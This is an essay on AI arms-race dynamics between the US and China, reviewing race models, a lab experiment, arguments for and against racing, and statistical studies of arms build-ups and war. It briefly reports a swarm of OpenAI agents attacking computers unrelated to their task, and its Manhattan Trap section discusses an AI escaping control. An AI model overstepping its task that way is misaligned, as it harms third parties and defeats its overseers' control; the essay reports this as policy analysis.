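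*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that enmity makes states less willing to wait until a technology is safe. If two evenly matched states both wait, each has an even chance of losing the race. An enmity of 0.2 means that losing counts as 0.2 and a disaster as 1, so each state expects a loss of 0.1. If deploying the weaker version has a 20% chance of settling the contest, it reduces that expected loss by 0.02. In the paper's main case, both states then wait if that version's risk of disaster is at least 2%. If enmity rises to 0.8, they wait only if the risk is at least 8%.

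### What rivals can see

AI labs develop and use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice until later that a lab has sped up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a fixed lag. A firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. It would keep that lead and the extra profits until disaster struck.

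With the numbers above and a hazard of 8%, the paper's formula allows pacing to survive a lag of up to about eight years. With a hazard of 6%, the limit is only about two years, because a race is less frightening and cheating is more tempting. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the two-year limit would fall to about eleven weeks. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, but if capabilities are hidden, racing can last at every level of hazard. The economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

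In the earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can never restart. If both firms can see each other perfectly, they eventually stop, although competition may lead them to go further than a monopolist would. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind while its unaware rival kept adding to the danger.

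Trust matters as well as speed of detection. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, both always race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can then do harm at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is fast enough.

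Other models give a more direct reason to worry about openness. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, this happens when decisiveness exceeds about 6. A state with a performance edge of 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning at that level, but only about 52% at a decisiveness of 1, so cutting corners would gain it little when decisiveness is low.

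The two sets of results differ because rivals learn different things and can respond differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn what their rival is doing and can punish it for speeding up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states learn how strong their rival is, and each then makes a single choice about safety. If they are close in strength, each is tempted to cut precautions, and neither can punish the other afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may play a different role where agreements are possible. Evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace should therefore support restraint, while news that a rival is only just behind could undermine restraint when there is no agreement.

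Timing also matters, because a race may become more decisive as it nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It was unclear how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast when it would have a bomb, and spending rose steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. If AI follows the same course, publishing how close the competitors are would become more dangerous as they approached the goal.

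Openness can also change who is ahead, since a state that sees a rival's work can copy it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a bitter and capable rival becomes more careful once it catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. But a state that was too far behind to compete may start once it has learned enough. The paper also suggests that in a very open world, a state with a temporary lead would hurry to use it.

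Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built its own missiles. The United States had 40 of them by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up, which fits Kreps's worry about states guessing at each other's capabilities.

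The example of harmful openness is the space race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do. The United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. A simpler explanation, that American leaders thought they were behind and tried to catch up, fits both.

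### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which paired volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development. It offers some evidence on how people respond to a rival they can watch, because the players saw each other's choices and progress after every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

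The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned at most a few extra pence per round. A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In the two riskier groups, players would earn more if both held back than if neither did. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Under the rules given to players, two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Choosing Unsafe was still tempting because a single unsafe choice could turn a tie into a win. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one such choice would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99, even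 in the 90% group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Neither of the researchers' advance predictions held up. The 10% group took significantly more risks than the others, so danger had some effect. But the researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people had played in the first two.

The strongest result, though not entirely secure, is that players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. In one version of the exploratory analysis, which covered 2,888 choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. When the researchers used the form of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed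 statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is borderline and applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely than those who were behind to choose it again.

The experiment provides some evidence about how individuals react to a rival's risk-taking, but much less about how governments do. The players faced no shared catastrophe, competed for £2, knew the exact odds and could not negotiate. A government deciding how fast to develop AI faces unknown odds, and it has advisers, voters and years in which to bargain. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

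## How could competing harder make a race safer?

In most of the models above, competitors rush when a rival makes progress, and rushing increases the danger. Many hawks accept this but still think competing harder can make a race safer. They make five independent arguments.

### A lead buys time for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an intelligence explosion during which developers might need to stop for six months, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment research. In his view, a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do either, while a country only two months ahead would not dare.

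Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty alone could make the race safer. If a few months' advantage might be decisive, either side could win by cheating, and each would fear that the other was about to. He therefore wanted the democracies to get well ahead before negotiating. Once China could see that it would lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and limits on proliferation.

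Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now makes a more cautious version of the case. In January 2026 he argued that AI companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he wanted them to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that this was because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

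Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing more would let those projects pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible.

Since 2023, the American lead over China has always been shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months in that period, and never by more than 14, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that even two years would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier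 Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei that the current lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of about two years would be enough, but other advocates of a longer lead may have no figure in mind. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be before it slowed down, none of them had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", took a lead of six to nine months to mean that "every month counts". If people consider every lead too small to let them slow down, a longer one will not make them more careful.

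The record so far gives the argument little support. Miles Brundage observed in 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better procedures explain some of the change, but Brundage also blamed competition, because companies kept releasing models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did.

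The United States was ahead of China throughout those two years, but its lead did not prevent the corner-cutting, perhaps because no single company held that lead. A lab that is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor cannot spend seven months on safety without falling behind, whatever China does. Amodei recognises this and proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits together, with government help where the law is an obstacle.

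There are some signs that Anthropic has made commercial sacrifices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires sacrifice and sometimes does not.

### Denial widens the lead

A country can also lengthen its lead by holding its rival back. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Trump administration had eased the limits by January 2026, but by November had tightened the rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argues for strict controls. In its view, democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and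 mainly need to avoid squandering it.

The gap in computing power is certainly large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

It is harder to say how much of that gap the controls caused, because American companies have also spent far more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The effect of the rental rules is easier to see. After they tightened, Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, while data centres in the region had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

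Estimates differ on how far behind Chinese models are and on whether the gap is growing. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed a steady gap. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute put China's best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By November, Tom's Hardware thought the lag might reach nine months.

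The figure most favorable to China comes from Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7% between American and Chinese models in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). It compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. The percentage means little because the scale has an arbitrary zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The models may still differ widely on difficult research tasks.

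The American lead may also be larger than release dates indicate. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

By any of these estimates, the lag is shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest. The Institute for Progress calculates from past trends that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs recover half of that lead by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that rate holds, export controls that halved China's computing power would lengthen the American lead by only about three months, and American labs could give up half of their own computing power and lose about the same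 amount.

Cutting off distillation might therefore achieve more than another round of chip controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic reports that new defences have so far reduced this collection by 90% to 99%, and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. The reduction may not last because, as ChinaTalk notes, distillers can still see what a model does when it writes and tests code, even when they can't see its reasoning.

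If copying matters this much, acceleration is a poor way to widen a lead. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who never overtakes the boat but speeds up whenever it does. A slowdown would then set the United States back less than hawks fear. In an example from ChinaTalk, Chinese labs gain six months of progress by following the Americans. If American labs held back each new model for six months longer, the Chinese would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. The article concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead, although limits on computing power or automated research would use up a chunk of its lead.

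Denial could weaken this effect over time. DeepSeek is already trying to replace American chips with Huawei's. If Chinese labs came to rely on their own chips and methods, they would have less reason to slow down when American labs did. Brundage also warns that two separate supply chains could make the world's computing power harder to track and give both governments less reason to negotiate.

### Speed shortens the dangerous period

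Sarah Kreps favors speed for a different reason, to shorten the uncertain period before AGI arrives. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI itself to ease tensions. It could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and if both sides used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

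Kreps's argument assumes moderate transparency. Governments and companies would not see each other's code, but they could follow progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. Without that openness, a faster race would give governments less time to find out what they are facing. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

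The argument also depends on how long the dangerous period would otherwise last. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%, and Amodei expected AI to match a Nobel laureate within a few years, according to Observer. If they are right, speeding up can save much less time.

Brundage thinks speed creates its own dangers. One is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Another is an attack by a state that fears a rival's AI will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and new thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A faster race would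 leave less time for similar work.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper about catastrophes that could end human civilisation, gives the general case for speed. The case depends largely on whether risk accumulates with time or with progress. Living with a large nuclear arsenal carries a risk every year, so reaching a safer world sooner reduces the total risk. Each test of a new kind of weapon also carries a risk, but testing sooner does not remove it.

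Suppose that a technology has to pass through five levels before it becomes safe. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe if each level takes two years, and if developers move twice as fast:

| Where the risk comes from | Two years per level | One year per level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every year spent at any level | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 2% for every new level, at any speed | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2% for every new level, doubled by haste | 9.6% | 18.5% |

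Speed helps only in the first row. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that as people grow richer, they will give up more consumption for safety, which also favours growth. But they accept that acceleration can backfire if policy is bad or if speed itself adds to the risk, and most models of AI races predict both conditions.

Gan's model contains both kinds of risk, and slowing down is still safer in that model because researchers use the time to make later levels less dangerous. Kreps's argument is strongest where nobody learns anything by waiting, such as when two secretive governments only grow more suspicious. It is weaker for loss of control, where extra time could help solve the problem.

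### The worse actor must not win

American politicians usually put the case for competing more simply. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that when calls for a slowdown grew in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that rushed regulation would mean losing the race to China. President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he'd "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots."

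Aschenbrenner argues that dictatorships have always ended, partly because dictators depend on soldiers and police who may turn against them. A ruler with obedient robots, mass surveillance and reliable lie detection might never face a coup or an uprising, and could impose the same system abroad. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes. His case doesn't depend on American values being superior, and he doesn't claim to know which values are right.

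Even if all of this is true, whether to race depends on how bad one thinks domination would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 6. Someone who thinks domination would be 80% as bad as the catastrophe should race, since 10 × 0.8 is more than 6, but someone who thinks it would be half as bad should not. Better forecasts will not settle this disagreement, because it is about values. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the level of enmity represents this judgement.

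In his remark, Cruz assumes that killer robots will exist and considers only which country will have them. If racing makes a loss of control more likely, another alternative is to have no such robots. An AI that nobody controls would also not be American in any useful sense.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model would not obviously lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of them.

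### Some rivals will exploit restraint

The fifth and last argument is that hawks are sometimes right about the other side. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this view formally in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000). The states in his model have a real conflict of interest, not just a prisoner's dilemma, and build weapons to get better terms from each other. They race in large part because they are uncertain how far the other side can or will go.

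Strength can prevent such a race. In an invented example, a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives up, and loses 4 by racing a round, whatever the outcome. If the challenger sees a 50% chance that the defender will give up, it expects to gain 5 − 4 = 1, so it races. If the defender has shown that it can easily keep up and the chance falls to 30%, the challenger expects 3 − 4 = −1 and does not start. A defender that promised restraint would make the race more likely. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, applies the same logic in recommending that the United States extend its lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

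Whether this describes China depends on what China wants. The House Homeland Security Committee sees China's free models as part of a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, describes a less alarming plan called "fast follow". In this account, Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence. They accept being a year or two behind in models, work for a decade to catch up in chips, and try to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons. Both accounts describe a serious competitor, but neither shows that China is racing to superintelligence, the contest hawks fear most.

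Chinese leaders have since given more attention to the danger. President Xi warned in June 2026 about a "loss of control", according to CBS News. But his government rejects calls to slow down, which it regards as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. After Amodei called for the largest possible lead, the Chinese foreign ministry complained that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance of AI. A hawk could interpret this as proof that China won't hold back, while a dove could interpret it as a sign that each country is provoking the other to escalate.

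A race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests that hawks can be right about the danger of pausing but wrong about how to address it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a scenario called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to close the gap, as hawks fear. In the model, this scenario ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting the laggard's supply of chips does not end it. The columnist notes that Amodei's essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on incidents with Beijing.

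Kydd's argument supports firmness towards a rival that races because it expects to win, but much less so towards one that races because it underestimates the danger or is afraid.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the main counter-argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that racing to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the two assumptions hawks use to justify it are both true. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments are rational, care most about survival, and understand what is at stake.

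An American project to build superintelligence could start a war, because China and Russia would regard it as a threat to their existence. They might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories was less risky than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman allow for three exceptions: the rival might not realise what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think it could still win.

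None of these strengthens the hawks' argument much. A rival that doesn't realise what superintelligence means has no reason to race for it. A project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. And a rival that still hopes to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for caution.

The hope that a lead would give the leader time for safety work therefore has a serious weakness. A lead long enough for that work may also be long enough to convince the rival that it has lost, which is when an attack becomes most tempting. Aschenbrenner expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid a last attempt at sabotage. But for the deal to work, China would have to believe that a country about to become all-powerful would keep its promise not to interfere. Neither good intentions nor a longer lead would solve this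 severe commitment problem.

Racing could also lead to a loss of control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped too fast for rivals to respond, and in theory such a jump is also the hardest to control. An AI that could defeat another superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country's survival if it escaped. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have extraordinary power over their fellow citizens. Haste and secrecy would leave the public with little say in how they used that power.

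Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and concentrated power as barriers that a country has to clear in turn. They do not estimate the chances, but if a country had an 80% chance of clearing each barrier, it would have only a 51% chance of clearing all three.

Hawks reasonably reply that the dangers of racing do not show that a country would be safe if it held back alone. If only China carried on, Americans would still risk a loss of control over AI, and would risk Chinese domination as well. Katzke and Futerman agree that the race is a stag hunt, in which each side cooperates only if it trusts the other to do the same. Their case against racing is therefore only as strong as the prospects for an agreement that each side can check. They are optimistic about such an agreement because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. But Vaynman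 and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, find civilian and military AI hard to tell apart.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the premises. They question whether winning would allow a country to dominate the losers completely, and argue that racing would increase nuclear instability and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They favour cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, which they think would bring most of the benefits of winning at a much lower risk.

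Together, the two papers weaken the case for racing whether or not winning gives a decisive advantage. If it does, rivals have a strong motive to attack whoever is about to win. If it doesn't, coming second is bearable, and a country has less reason to accept the dangers of a race.

### If the prize is smaller

The prize for winning may well be smaller. Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence, and Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other countries could probably keep rough military parity. A smaller prize would weaken some of the five arguments more than others.

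If winning the race gave no decisive advantage, the claim that the worse actor must not win would weaken the most, because China could not impose a permanent order on everyone else. It could still use AI to tighten control at home, spy on other countries and gain influence over those that relied on its models. These are good reasons to compete, but they would not justify a large risk of catastrophe.

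Amodei's rule limits any slowdown to the length of the American lead because he thinks it too dangerous for China to get ahead. If a few months of Chinese leadership were merely unwelcome, the United States could pause for longer than its lead. A lead would still provide time, but the United States would need it less, and how large it should be would be a much less urgent question.

Without a decisive prize, denying China advanced chips would hold up better as a strategy, because it would still limit the computing power available for cyberattacks and weapons. It might also be safer than in a race for such a prize, since China would be less likely to see export controls as a threat to its survival. The controls would still push China towards making its own chips.

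Kreps's argument does not depend on a decisive prize. Governments can stumble into war over capabilities they only imagine, so she would still want the ambiguous period to be short. Her argument could fail if there is secrecy or if each new step carries its own risk.

Kydd's argument would also hold if the prize were smaller, since a rival may be ambitious whatever the prize's size. But firmness would then require less, because a country that can stay safe by keeping roughly level only has to convince its rival that it will keep up. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction, noting that the United States can try to stay ahead of China in technology generally without racing to build superintelligence.

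## Do arms build-ups cause wars or prevent them?

Hawks expect military strength to keep the peace, while doves expect it to provoke the other side. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) contrasts the ancient maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war with the modern one that arms races inevitably lead to war. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to test these beliefs by counting cases. Their data cover soldiers, ships and military budgets rather than AI, but they provide a long record of how competition between armed rivals has ended.

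### Counting the wars

Studies usually compare how often serious disputes between states become wars when they follow a mutual build-up and when they don't. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) made this comparison for disputes between major powers. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat Wallace's study with disputes from 1816 to 1970 and got a very different result. Three of the 13 disputes that followed a build-up became wars, against nine of the 73 that didn't. The gap between 23% and 12% could easily be chance, but 13 cases are too few to show that build-ups are harmless. The true rate of war after a build-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Diehl also reported that almost 77% of the wars came without a build-up. This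 is not strong evidence against Wallace, because about 85% of all the disputes came without one too.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Wallace measured an arms race. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending and multiplied the two growth rates, so that the score would be high only if both were arming fast. But the score can also be high when only one country is arming fast. Growth of 40% a year on one side and 2% on the other gives 80, about the same as 9% on both sides. The political scientist Miller notes that Wallace never published the measure, so other researchers could not check it.

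Wallace also split the World Wars into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair as a separate war. A war of three countries against two would count as six. Most of the cases that supported Wallace came from these pairs, and some are odd examples of a dispute escalating. The Soviet Union and Japan, for instance, count as going to war in 1945, when World War II was nearly over.

Even when two countries race before going to war, the race may not have caused the war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 after competing to build up their navies, but the historian Hew Strachan argues in *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War* that this competition did not cause the war. According to Huntington, the naval race had slowed after 1912, when Germany accepted a British lead of 16 to 10 in large warships.

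Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. Every test found a positive, statistically significant link between arms races and war. In one test, which used Diehl's measure, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a build-up became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 others. If build-ups made no difference, about six of the 53 would have become wars, and a gap this large would occur only about three times in 10,000. Leaving out the disputed World War pairs changed little. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

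In 2025 Miller repeated the comparison with newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals. The codebook, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, defines a build-up as both rivals raising their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years. Historical evidence must also suggest that they were arming against each other. Miller excluded arming that was part of a war already under way, such as China and Japan's arming from 1940 to 1944. War followed in 20 of the 95 confrontations that came after a build-up (21%) and in 180 of the 2,229 others (8%).

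| Study | Became wars after a build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Apart from Wallace's extreme result, war was about two to three times as likely after a build-up. But roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed a build-up did not become wars, and in Miller's data, nine in ten wars happened without a build-up.

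The coding of arms build-ups is unsettled. Miller compiled the data for teaching, is still revising the measure of build-ups, and warns against using it uncritically. Travlos and Daskalopoulou found that newer ways of identifying build-ups raise questions about earlier results for Greece and Turkey.

### States arm because they expect war

Governments arm when they expect to fight, so war could be more common after build-ups even if build-ups did not cause it. Researchers call this the selection problem. In a hypothetical set of 240 disputes, 40 are dangerous and 200 are milder. Whatever anyone does about weapons, 30% of the dangerous disputes and 5% of the milder ones end in war. If states arm before 30 of the dangerous disputes and 20 of the milder ones, then 10 of the 50 disputes that follow a build-up end in war (20%), compared with 12 of the other 190 (about 6%).

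These invented figures look much like Sample's and Miller's, even though weapons had no effect in this example. Even if arming had helped, cutting the risk of war in the dangerous disputes from 30% to 20%, the rate of war after a build-up would still be 14%, more than twice the rate elsewhere.

Selection can also hide successful deterrence. All four counts start with disputes, so they leave out any case where a build-up deterred a rival from starting one. They therefore test only whether arming keeps existing disputes from becoming wars.

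Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. They wanted tests that weighed several causes at once. Miller favours a partly indirect account, in which states usually quarrel over something else first, most often territory, and arming then deepens mistrust, closes off peaceful options and strengthens hardliners at home. Wallace's minimum claim, that arms races are an early warning of war, could be true even if arming had no effect on whether war broke out.

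Long-standing rivalry is the most obvious common cause of build-ups and war, since old enemies both arm and fight. The paper *Just Part of the Game?* by Rider, Findley and Diehl examines this problem. Miller's figures offer a partial test, because they cover only confrontations between strategic rivals. War was still more common after a build-up, so the link is not just a difference between rivals and other states. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and rivals probably arm most when relations are at their worst.

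### Military spending over 75 years

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, approach the selection problem in another way. They test "critical deterrence", the theory that military spending reduces conflict by raising its expected cost, with data on 161 countries over 75 years. They relate each country's spending in one year to whether it was in armed conflict in that year or in any of the next 20:

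conflict = country effect + year effect + γ × log(spending) + β × earlier conflict + error

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as having a hostile neighbour, and the year effect removes worldwide trends. The term for earlier conflict accounts for the fact that fighting tends to continue from one year to the next. With these controls, γ shows whether a country is more or less likely to be in conflict after it spends more than usual.

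Without country and year effects, a 12% rise in spending, about the size of an average yearly change, goes with a 1.9% higher chance of conflict in the same year. With them, the increase is 0.18%, which is effectively zero. Ten years later, the chance of conflict is about 2% lower.

These percentages are relative, so the long-run benefit is small. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26% of years, and a 2% reduction would bring that to about 25.5%. Benmelech and Monteiro estimate that raising spending by 12% every year for a decade, which would more than triple a country's military budget, would lower the risk by 8.3%, to about 24%.

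Their method does not isolate cause as well as an experiment would, because it includes no changes in spending known to be unrelated to the threat of war. They accept that governments spend more when conflict looks likely, but argue that this makes spending look more dangerous than it is, so the true effect should be at least as peaceful as their estimate. They also calculate that hidden causes would have to be 1.5 to 2 times as influential as the factors they control for to cancel the long-run effect.

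The argument about bias is persuasive for the short run but less so for the long run. If governments spend most when tensions peak, those tensions will often have eased a decade later. Conflict would then decline even if the weapons deterred nobody.

For a race between great powers, the effect on each type of conflict matters more than the average effect. The long-run decline is entirely in fighting between governments and armed groups such as rebels. Benmelech and Monteiro found no discernible effect on conflict between states, though countries were in such conflicts in only 3% of the years studied.

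They also examined pairs of countries and found no significant effect of military spending on direct conflict between them. When they added indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies, an 11% rise in the pair's combined spending was associated with a reduction in conflict of about 5% ten years later. They suggest that spending may therefore deter states more than it deters rebels. But this result is based on at most 61 conflicts and excludes pairs that never fought, which may include those where deterrence worked best. When they included every pair, they found no significant effect.

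The results also vary by type of government and period. Among democracies, a 12% rise in spending was associated with a 3.6% lower chance of conflict in the long run, while among autocracies it made little difference. Benmelech and Monteiro take this as evidence that intentions matter, because democracies are less likely to arm for an attack. The finding that build-ups do no harm in the short run is weaker for the Cold War, since in data ending in the mid-1990s, higher spending was associated with more conflict in the same year.

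Higher spending also made the conflicts that did occur deadlier. A 12% increase in spending by all participants was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year, which offsets some of the benefit of fewer conflicts.

### Was arming the best option?

A government could not decide whether to arm from the average effect alone, even if that effect were known exactly. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, proposes asking whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. If it is, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war, because the alternatives would have been worse. If the build-up suits those circumstances badly, it makes the state less safe and war needlessly likely.

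In 1909 Britain suspected Germany of secretly exceeding its announced naval programme and built four extra battleships. Huntington notes that the suspicion turned out to be groundless. In the 1930s Stanley Baldwin's government was reluctant to believe reports of a German air build-up, which seriously delayed British rearmament. A statistical count would include the 1930s case as an arms race that ended in war, and so as evidence against arming, but by Glaser's test Britain's mistake was to arm too late.

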